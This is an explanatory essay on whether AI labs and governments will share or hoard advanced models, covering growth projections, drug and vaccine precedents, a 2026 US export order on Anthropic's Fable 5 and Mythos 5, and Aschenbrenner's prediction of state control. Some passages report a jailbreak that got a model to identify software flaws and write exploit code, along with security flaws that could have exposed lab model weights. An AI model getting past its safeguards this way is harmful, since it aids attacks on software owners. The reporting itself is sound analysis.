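A lab may also earn more by using a model than by selling it. It could have the model design drugs and sell the drugs, or have it do the research for an even better model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as saying that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, Anthropic would have a strong reason to use its chips for research. A commenter in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts that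 a lab with the only superintelligence would keep its best system in-house and sell the second-best. If a rival had an equally good model, it could take the customers that the first lab turned away, so a lab would lose less by holding back if it had a larger lead.

Voters may also object to exports. If data centres serving German factories raised electricity bills in Virginia, Virginians might ask why their state should put up with it. A shortage of data-centre capacity would make this worse, because someone at home would be waiting for any capacity sold abroad.

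### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country that kept its best AI at home might be able to dominate the world without conquering anyone. Davidson argues that its economy could grow much faster than everyone else's, until other countries' economies were tiny by comparison.

Davidson argues that AGI and capable robots would let a country quickly turn its profits into more workers, which it can't do at present. The new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would speed up over time. He illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one economy is eight times as large as another and begins by growing 3% a year, the smaller one begins at less than 0.4%. After 25 years the larger economy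 has quadrupled while the smaller one has grown by about 10%, and the ratio between them has risen from 8 to 29. Taken literally, the formula makes the larger economy infinite after 33 years, so it can describe only part of the process.

A simpler calculation assumes that a country starts with 25% of world output and grows at a steady 30% a year. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses that rate as its threshold for "explosive" growth of world output. The following table shows the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

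| Growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader produces half of world output | Years until it produces 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| 15% a year | 9.0 | 26.9 |
| 3% for two years, then 30% a year | Never (its share stops at 35%) | Never |

In the first row, the rest of the world's share falls from 75% to 10% in about 14 years, but its output rises by 52%. People there could be considerably richer and still have hardly any influence. The last row depends on how quickly other countries catch up. If they reach the leader's growth rate after two years, the leader's share rises by only ten percentage points and then stays constant.

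The first obstacle Davidson considers to one country outgrowing the rest is trade. If the rest of the world trades freely, it forms an economy three times the size of America's, which he reasons should grow faster. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. The United States and its allies already have that much together, and America might reach it alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

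No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson thinks a leading country could survive a break with its suppliers. If every country's output fell by two thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could rebuild. It might also threaten a break to get better terms of trade, or gradually reduce its dependence.

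Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious problem. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because copying an invention is easier than making one, and other countries could copy an AI leader too. To stop them, the American government would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make. He thinks this is possible if a small group seized power, or if America and its allies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind, but otherwise he doubts that American companies and voters would accept it. His overall conclusion is tentative, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

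The commenter who expects labs to keep their best systems thinks that copying would be too slow. If AI were making progress at 100 times the normal speed in one country, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replies that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. They eventually notice that Davidson had assumed Germans would have powerful AI of their own or be able to buy it, while his critic had assumed they wouldn't.

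How much a delay matters depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the rest of the world is six months behind a leader that grows 30% a year, the leader's share rises only from 25% to 27%. If the leader instead doubles its output every month, it grows 64-fold in those six months and produces more than 95% of world output before anyone else gets started. Monthly doubling would require factories that can copy themselves at a speed nobody has come close to. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, though he later gave more weight to faster growth.

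Davidson also considers whether an alliance would hesitate to leave other countries behind, because some of its members might later leave the rest behind too. If 100 countries were equal, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the alliance together, and a single country acting alone wouldn't face this problem.

A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after others matched its technology. Davidson isn't sure, though, that a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of these resources.

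He also considers whether a company could come to own more than the rest of the world combined. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then built up $1 trillion of factories and equipment and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates everyone else owns. He calls this unlikely but plausible. A government would have strong reasons to intervene long before it happened.

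### What happened with HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines

Medicines test both arguments, because private companies have repeatedly controlled products that people abroad needed to stay alive. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996. In 2000, a year's treatment still cost more than $10,000 per patient, far more than most Africans with the disease could afford. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, about 97% less. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poor countries, was paying less than $45 a year for a better one.

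Competition lowered the price, and it was possible because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Indian companies could legally copy drugs that were under patent elsewhere. But low prices were not enough. At the end of 2002, nearly two years after Cipla's offer, only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment. The number rose quickly after the Global Fund and the American government's AIDS programme began paying for treatment, and by 2024 more than 31 million people worldwide were receiving it.

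Open-weight models could do for AI what Cipla did for HIV drugs. They may arrive sooner, since open models currently lag closed ones by months, while Africans waited at least five years for cheap HIV drugs. But a chemist can buy a pill and work out what is in it, whereas customers of a closed model never get a copy to examine. Distillation is the nearest substitute, and labs are trying to prevent it. A copied model also needs expensive chips every time someone uses it.

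COVID-19 vaccines went first to countries that could pay early or that had factories. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to have 2 billion doses available that year but delivered fewer than 1 billion. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccinating 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization had urged, would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths.

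Government export limits caused part of this gap. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, but India largely stopped exporting vaccines in March 2021, as infections surged there, and did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. The United States used its power to put government orders first and exported very few doses in the early months. The European Union required permission for exports, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, but the EU approved nearly all other requests and exported on a large scale. Rich countries also contributed to the gap by reserving most of the early supply before the vaccines were approved.

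The vaccine companies' good intentions made less difference than one might have hoped. AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic, but India stopped exports of the doses that the Serum Institute was making there. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents while the pandemic lasted, but most manufacturers lacked the equipment and know-how to make its vaccine.

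Superintelligence would probably spread more like HIV drugs if foreigners could copy it and afford to run it, and more like COVID-19 vaccines if it depended on scarce chips that a few governments controlled. The vaccine shortage eased within about a year, but waiting a year for superintelligence could harm a country far more if the leading country were growing at close to the speeds Davidson considers.

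### What foreign suppliers could demand in return

American labs need foreign suppliers too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese and German companies supply essential materials, mirrors and lasers. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

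In exchange for continued supplies, the Netherlands might demand that its companies and armed forces get new models on the same day and at the same price as their American counterparts. Taiwan might ask for some of the chips it makes to go into data centres on its own soil, along with copies of the models' weights, so that it could keep running the models if America cut it off. The suppliers might prefer money, and Davidson suggests that ASML could bargain hard over the profits from machines that its engineers and a lab's AI designed together. If the leading lab refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the next one.

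Promises of future access would be easier to enforce if supplies arrived gradually. Chips a lab already has will keep working, so stopping deliveries would hurt the lab slowly, mostly by limiting its next models. ASML could apply pressure more quickly by withholding the regular maintenance and spare parts its machines need.

The United States could retaliate. An American subsidiary of ASML makes the light sources for ASML's most advanced machines, and American export rules cover many foreign products that contain American technology. Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. Suppliers also want to sell, for the same reasons that labs do, and the Dutch government would hurt one of its country's largest companies if it stopped ASML's exports. Several countries acting together would have more leverage, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal. Their leverage will probably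 shrink as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, and Davidson's critic expects superintelligent AI to find ways around ASML altogether. Countries that want guarantees would therefore do better to ask for them now.

Even a successful bargain might not benefit many people. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany together have about 300 million inhabitants, less than 4% of the world's population. Nigeria has no company like ASML, so it would benefit only if one of these countries bargained on its behalf or let it buy what the bargain had secured.

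## Foreign access to the strongest models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, although Anthropic wanted to sell one of them worldwide. The order, which lasted less than three weeks, is the clearest test so far of how much a lab's willingness to export matters when its home government objects.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already been limiting access to its strongest model. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. The same skill could help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

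Foreign institutions soon asked for access. According to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have it so that competition would be fair. Several American banks already had access. According to Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, the only known foreign user for most of the spring was the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and European Commission officials went to San Francisco in late May to negotiate.

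On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos. They included operators of power, water and healthcare systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026). Anthropic didn't name them, but Bug relays a *Financial Times* list of 14 countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the new users included her government and several Japanese financial institutions, and that Japan was "very grateful", according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

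None of the 14 countries is in Africa or Latin America. People there could still benefit from the project, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, and Anthropic says the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But a Nigerian bank that uses its own software would have to wait for someone else to examine it.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

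Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. The letter actually required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, which Anthropic did not have. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq (2026).

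Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but a German engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa is still a foreign national. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and one business account may serve staff from 30 countries. Even a check that caught 99% of foreigners would miss a million out of every 100 million, and a wilful violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

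The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing capacity, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in talks with the government before the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

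Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. It later tested other models on the flaw that Fable 5 had exploited, and all of them could exploit it too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

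David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave a different account. He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and that the administration was "bewildered" because the company had always called safety its highest priority. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts, because the government never published the letter or its evidence, and Anthropic ran the tests that cleared its own model. However, Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

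If the jailbreak was dangerous, Americans could have misused it too. The order singled out foreigners because the Commerce Department was relying on export law, which gives it power over what foreigners receive but no general power to recall a product from Americans.

### How access came back

The government restored access in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic described those it reconnected as US organisations. Everyone else was still waiting for access to Fable 5.

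On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

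Anthropic promised to give US officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research. These promises give Washington more influence over future models, and no other government received the same ones.

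Foreign users waited longer for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. Some weeks later only approved American institutions could use it, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The order had not named the older Mythos Preview, so allies may still have had access to that model.

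The order shows that the US government can stop a company from selling abroad within hours, even when the company disagrees and has hundreds of millions of users. It is much weaker evidence that the government would keep the benefits of superintelligence for Americans. The ban was about safeguards and lasted 18 days, and on its first full day Sacks said the administration wanted Fable back in general release as soon as possible. A government trying to hoard the model would have had little reason to say that or to lift the ban so quickly.

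But the next ban might be easier to keep in place. This one also cut off American customers, which gave them good reason to complain. During the ban, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, Mondaq reports. A company that can reliably identify foreigners can cut them off and keep serving Americans, so a future order could do much less damage in the United States.

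### GPT-5.6 and review before release

The government also limited access to an OpenAI model, without any known order. On 26 June OpenAI said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration approved the partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. According to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, it also said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

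Officially, such cooperation is voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets developers show the government advanced models before release, and gives officials up to 30 days to check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. The order says explicitly that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government imposed one on Anthropic, even though the company had given it a preview of its model. Mondaq therefore questions how voluntary the reviews are. OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused, which may explain why a request was enough.

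Informal requests are quick, and a short delay can give banks and hospitals time to repair their systems before attackers get a new model. But a foreign customer has no formal decision to appeal and may never learn whether the lab or the government was responsible.

### How one letter can stop exports

American export rules usually work through published lists. A company looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, can also require a licence for certain exports by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. The requirement is legally binding once the company has been informed, without a published rule or a period for public comment.

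BIS has used such letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. According to Just Security, they normally concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and often come before a wider public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

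If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, US law generally treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Permanent residents of the United States are normally exempt, but engineers on temporary visas are not. An export order could therefore bar some of Anthropic's own staff in San Francisco from using a model they might have helped to build.

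The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the Commerce Department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

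The government has a reasonable case. One way it can impose an interim control under the 2018 act is to inform a person that a licence is required, and a model that can break into computer systems would interest foreign spies. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were murky.

The main statutory doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's computers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked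 it. The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) says that this can be true, but only case by case. A detailed answer about a missile's guidance system might qualify.

The order's breadth is another problem. The rule about military intelligence names particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for everyone abroad. The order covers even users with no intelligence role, such as a Canadian hospital, although a Russian agent might pretend to work for one. The Harvard Law Review adds that the regulations exempt software already widely disseminated, an exemption Anthropic could plausibly claim because Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days.

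This exemption partly reflects the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and, to some extent, people's access to information. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption export controls that the amendment protects computer source code. That precedent could help a challenger, but it doesn't establish that the amendment protects access to a commercial AI model, and courts often defer to the government on national security.

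Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued to have the order cancelled. It filed in a federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), claiming that the government had exceeded its powers under both export-control and emergency law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Such cases are hard to win, partly because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of government agencies. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although it was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute. The department lifted the order a week after Legion filed. A lab that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may well prefer a quick settlement to a legal victory a year later, but settlements leave the limits of the government's power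 unclear.

### Responses abroad

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use this leverage. Gomez sells an alternative to American models, so the order also helped promote his business. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*), so it had reason to agree with him. The European Commission said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to manage without foreign suppliers.

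At a G7 summit lunch in June with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. This argument is more promising than an appeal to fairness because it gives Americans a self-interested reason to keep exporting.

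By 27 June, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched models that they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). They can hardly have built the models from scratch in the two weeks since the ban began, so the ban probably affected their marketing more than their research.

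Customers who downloaded Chinese open-weight models had more direct protection against being cut off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and CAISI judged it about equal overall to an American model from six months earlier. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models in mid-2026 handled roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that offers a choice of models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so the Chinese share of the whole market could be much lower.

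Governments had started to support domestic models before the ban. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop a national model, and Swiss public institutions released an open one, Apertus, the following month. Canada has a stake in Cohere. A government that funds a weaker model is buying a kind of insurance. Its hospitals might use Fable 5 on most days and, if Washington cut them off, keep working with the lower-quality domestic model.

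This insurance usually depends on American technology too, because most developers want Nvidia's chips. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 600 million people. BIS fears that chips sent there will end up in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), and BIS can add more countries.

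The rule also restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a lab would use to train a frontier model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export. BIS therefore claimed power over the remote use of a model in June and the remote use of chips in November, both of which it used to leave alone.

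The November rule doesn't restrict ordinary foreign use of American models. It also cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Companies could tell in advance which models the Diffusion Rule covered. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted weights that a developer had already published. The letter to Anthropic contained no general threshold that other labs or customers could have used to plan ahead.

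### Who abroad can use the models in December 2026

Most people abroad can now buy access to the strongest general models, though often not on the first day. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September, according to Geo News' *OpenAI begins rollout of powerful new AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has been available since 17 November to subscribers on several paid plans and to programmers who connect their own software to it, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

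Google began more cautiously with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it gave access only to vetted cybersecurity partners and barred them from sharing it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Two weeks later it opened the model worldwide to paying subscribers, developers and businesses, as Quintet (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon Rolls Out in Canada, But You'll Have to Pay*. At the present pace of model improvement, a two-week delay does foreign users little harm.

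Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to the general public but still restricts Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply, according to an announcement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement doesn't say they must be American, so a research institute in Lagos can now apply, which it couldn't in April. Large business customers can also use Mythos through Anthropic's security product, according to TecAdmin.

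The remaining limits are mostly location and price. Anthropic still excludes the eleven countries on its list, and OpenAI and Google also don't offer their models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Elsewhere people can legally subscribe, but many can't afford to. A year of a $20-a-month subscription would cost about a fifth of Nigeria's annual GDP per person.

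## Aschenbrenner's argument that the state will take charge

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use Anthropic's newest models, but Anthropic's managers still ran the company. Two years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would go much further and be in charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published his argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 165-page essay series *Situational Awareness*.

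### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks The Project will happen whether or not it is a good idea. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will keep improving at about its recent pace, reaching AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by about 2030.
2. Huge revenues, automated jobs and at least one frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, will convince scientists, executives and officials that this is happening.
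3. Officials will conclude that superintelligence could decide a war, and that a lead of a few months might be enough.
4. When the US government recognises a danger of that size, it acts late but on an enormous scale, as it did with the atomic bomb and Covid-19.
5. Start-ups cannot protect superintelligence from spies, put it under a lawful chain of command, make safety decisions about it under wartime pressure or keep it from hostile states, so acting will mean bringing their work under government direction.
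6. Therefore the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, in some form, by 2027 or 2028.

If each of the first five steps had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were right would be about 33%. The government could still take charge for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan, so 33% would not be the probability of the conclusion.

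Aschenbrenner also recommends The Project, and this recommendation depends on the claim that a government would handle superintelligence better than private companies would. He admits that governments have poor incentives and says there are "no good options", but he considers The Project the only sane choice. Since he thinks it is coming anyway, he wants it to start early, while there is time to secure the labs.

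Most of the chapter explains why the United States needs The Project. That supports the prediction only if officials come to agree, and even then they may not act. American health experts warned for years that the country needed a larger stockpile of masks, but it entered the Covid-19 pandemic without one.

Aschenbrenner says formal nationalisation is possible, but he thinks the labs are more likely to work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He doesn't expect soldiers to occupy OpenAI's offices. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might set up a joint venture, and the labs might agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). In a footnote he points out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one, so the arrangement he expects would leave more in private hands than is normal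 for a weapon of mass destruction.

His phrase "some form" makes the prediction hard to test. If any defence contract counted, the prediction would already have come true, since Anthropic signed one worth $200 million, less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A more demanding test is whether officials decide when the labs train a new model, who may hold its weights and who may use it.

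Aschenbrenner expects the government to keep military uses and private companies to take up civilian ones "once the initial peril has passed". Boeing built bombers for the US military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and private companies built nuclear power stations after the government had built the bomb. He also expects companies to publish the weights of models a couple of years behind the frontier. A hospital in Nairobi might therefore get a useful model eventually, but he gives no date for the end of the peril.

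### Does military importance lead to state control?

American armed forces depend on private companies for electricity, computer chips and rockets. SpaceX launches American spy satellites and also sells internet connections to households around the world. The government buys from SpaceX and restricts some of the company's exports, but it hasn't taken the company over. A technology can therefore be vital to national defence while its makers remain fairly independent.

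Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than the internet. He expects it to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, partly through hacking and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy nuclear forces before they could launch. If officials believed a company was about to have such a weapon, it's hard to imagine them leaving its chief executive in sole command.

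But a nuclear bomb is easy to separate from a nuclear power station, while the same model weights might design both a gene therapy and a virus. Labs try to separate these uses with filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If filters work, the government could take control of the unfiltered version and let the company sell the filtered one worldwide. If they don't, the government has a reason to control both. A suspected failure of Fable 5's filters led to the June order.

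AI may also be harder to keep from others than the bomb was. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of his forecasts, points out that nuclear weapons require uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states can guard, while anyone who obtains model weights can copy them endlessly. Rivals can also rediscover the methods, even if the government takes over every American lab. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 after spending far less than leading American labs.

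Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium in nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which few countries could afford. Anyone who stole the weights of a superintelligence would still need a great many chips to run as many copies as its owner could. The expense of clusters and the need for chips give a government some hope of keeping its lead, but less than if it controlled a material that nobody else could make or buy.

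### Would Washington change course suddenly?

Aschenbrenner expects the US to react to AI as it did to Covid, slowly at first and then drastically. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending, more than 10% of a year's national output. Aschenbrenner also recounts how Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, after an American committee had spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was possible.

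These examples do show that a government's inaction today is a poor guide to what it will do after a shock. But Aschenbrenner chose two cases in which the government eventually acted. Most climate scientists agreed decades ago that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, yet Congress has never responded on the scale of 2020 or 1941. Covid-19 was already killing people when Congress acted, and the United States entered the Second World War the same month the full-scale bomb effort began. Without a comparable shock from AI, officials might go on arguing about forecasts. Aschenbrenner accepts that much depends on what warnings they get.

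The US government could also intervene more mildly, as it did during the pandemic. Through Operation Warp Speed, it paid for vaccine research and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna and the other companies kept their patents and management, and later sold doses abroad. This fits Aschenbrenner's expectation of contracts, but it doesn't support his claim that the government will be in command. The atomic bomb project is a better precedent for government command, although in 1941 there was no bomb industry with shareholders and millions of customers for the government to take over.

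The government might not have to step in to fund the expansion either. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and electricity, but private companies have so far financed their own expansion.

Some people in Washington took up his idea. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The commission proposed signing long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and giving the project top priority for supplies. It didn't propose seizing the companies. Critics objected that its report contained little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI. The commission can't fund the programme, and Congress hasn't done so.

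Around the same time, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* called for "moonshot" programmes modelled partly on the Manhattan Project. The think tank was founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which also invoked the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department's laboratories to use AI for science, but it doesn't put AI companies under government command.

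The predicted dates also depend on how fast AI improves. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind the prediction of AGI by 2027. If AGI took until 2035, Aschenbrenner could still be right about how the government would react, even if he was badly wrong about the date.

### Could companies protect superintelligence from spies?

Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of espionage alone justifies The Project. If China steals the weights, the United States loses its lead, and a lab's safety precautions stop mattering because someone less careful has the same model. He would have the core researchers work in a secure government facility, with strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

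The most detailed support comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris, from the company Gladstone AI, spent 12 months investigating how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former intelligence officers, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They also inspected a data centre with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing about $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together could have let someone extract the company's most valuable model weights. He said managers knew about the flaws for months without fixing them.

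Harris and Harris conclude that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to people or systems inside them. Readers can't check most of the evidence, because many interviewees are anonymous and the published version leaves out sensitive details. Harris and Harris also drew on contacts they had built up over several years, some of whom had come to them because they were worried about security. The interviews are useful for finding weaknesses, but readers can't tell from them how much China has stolen.

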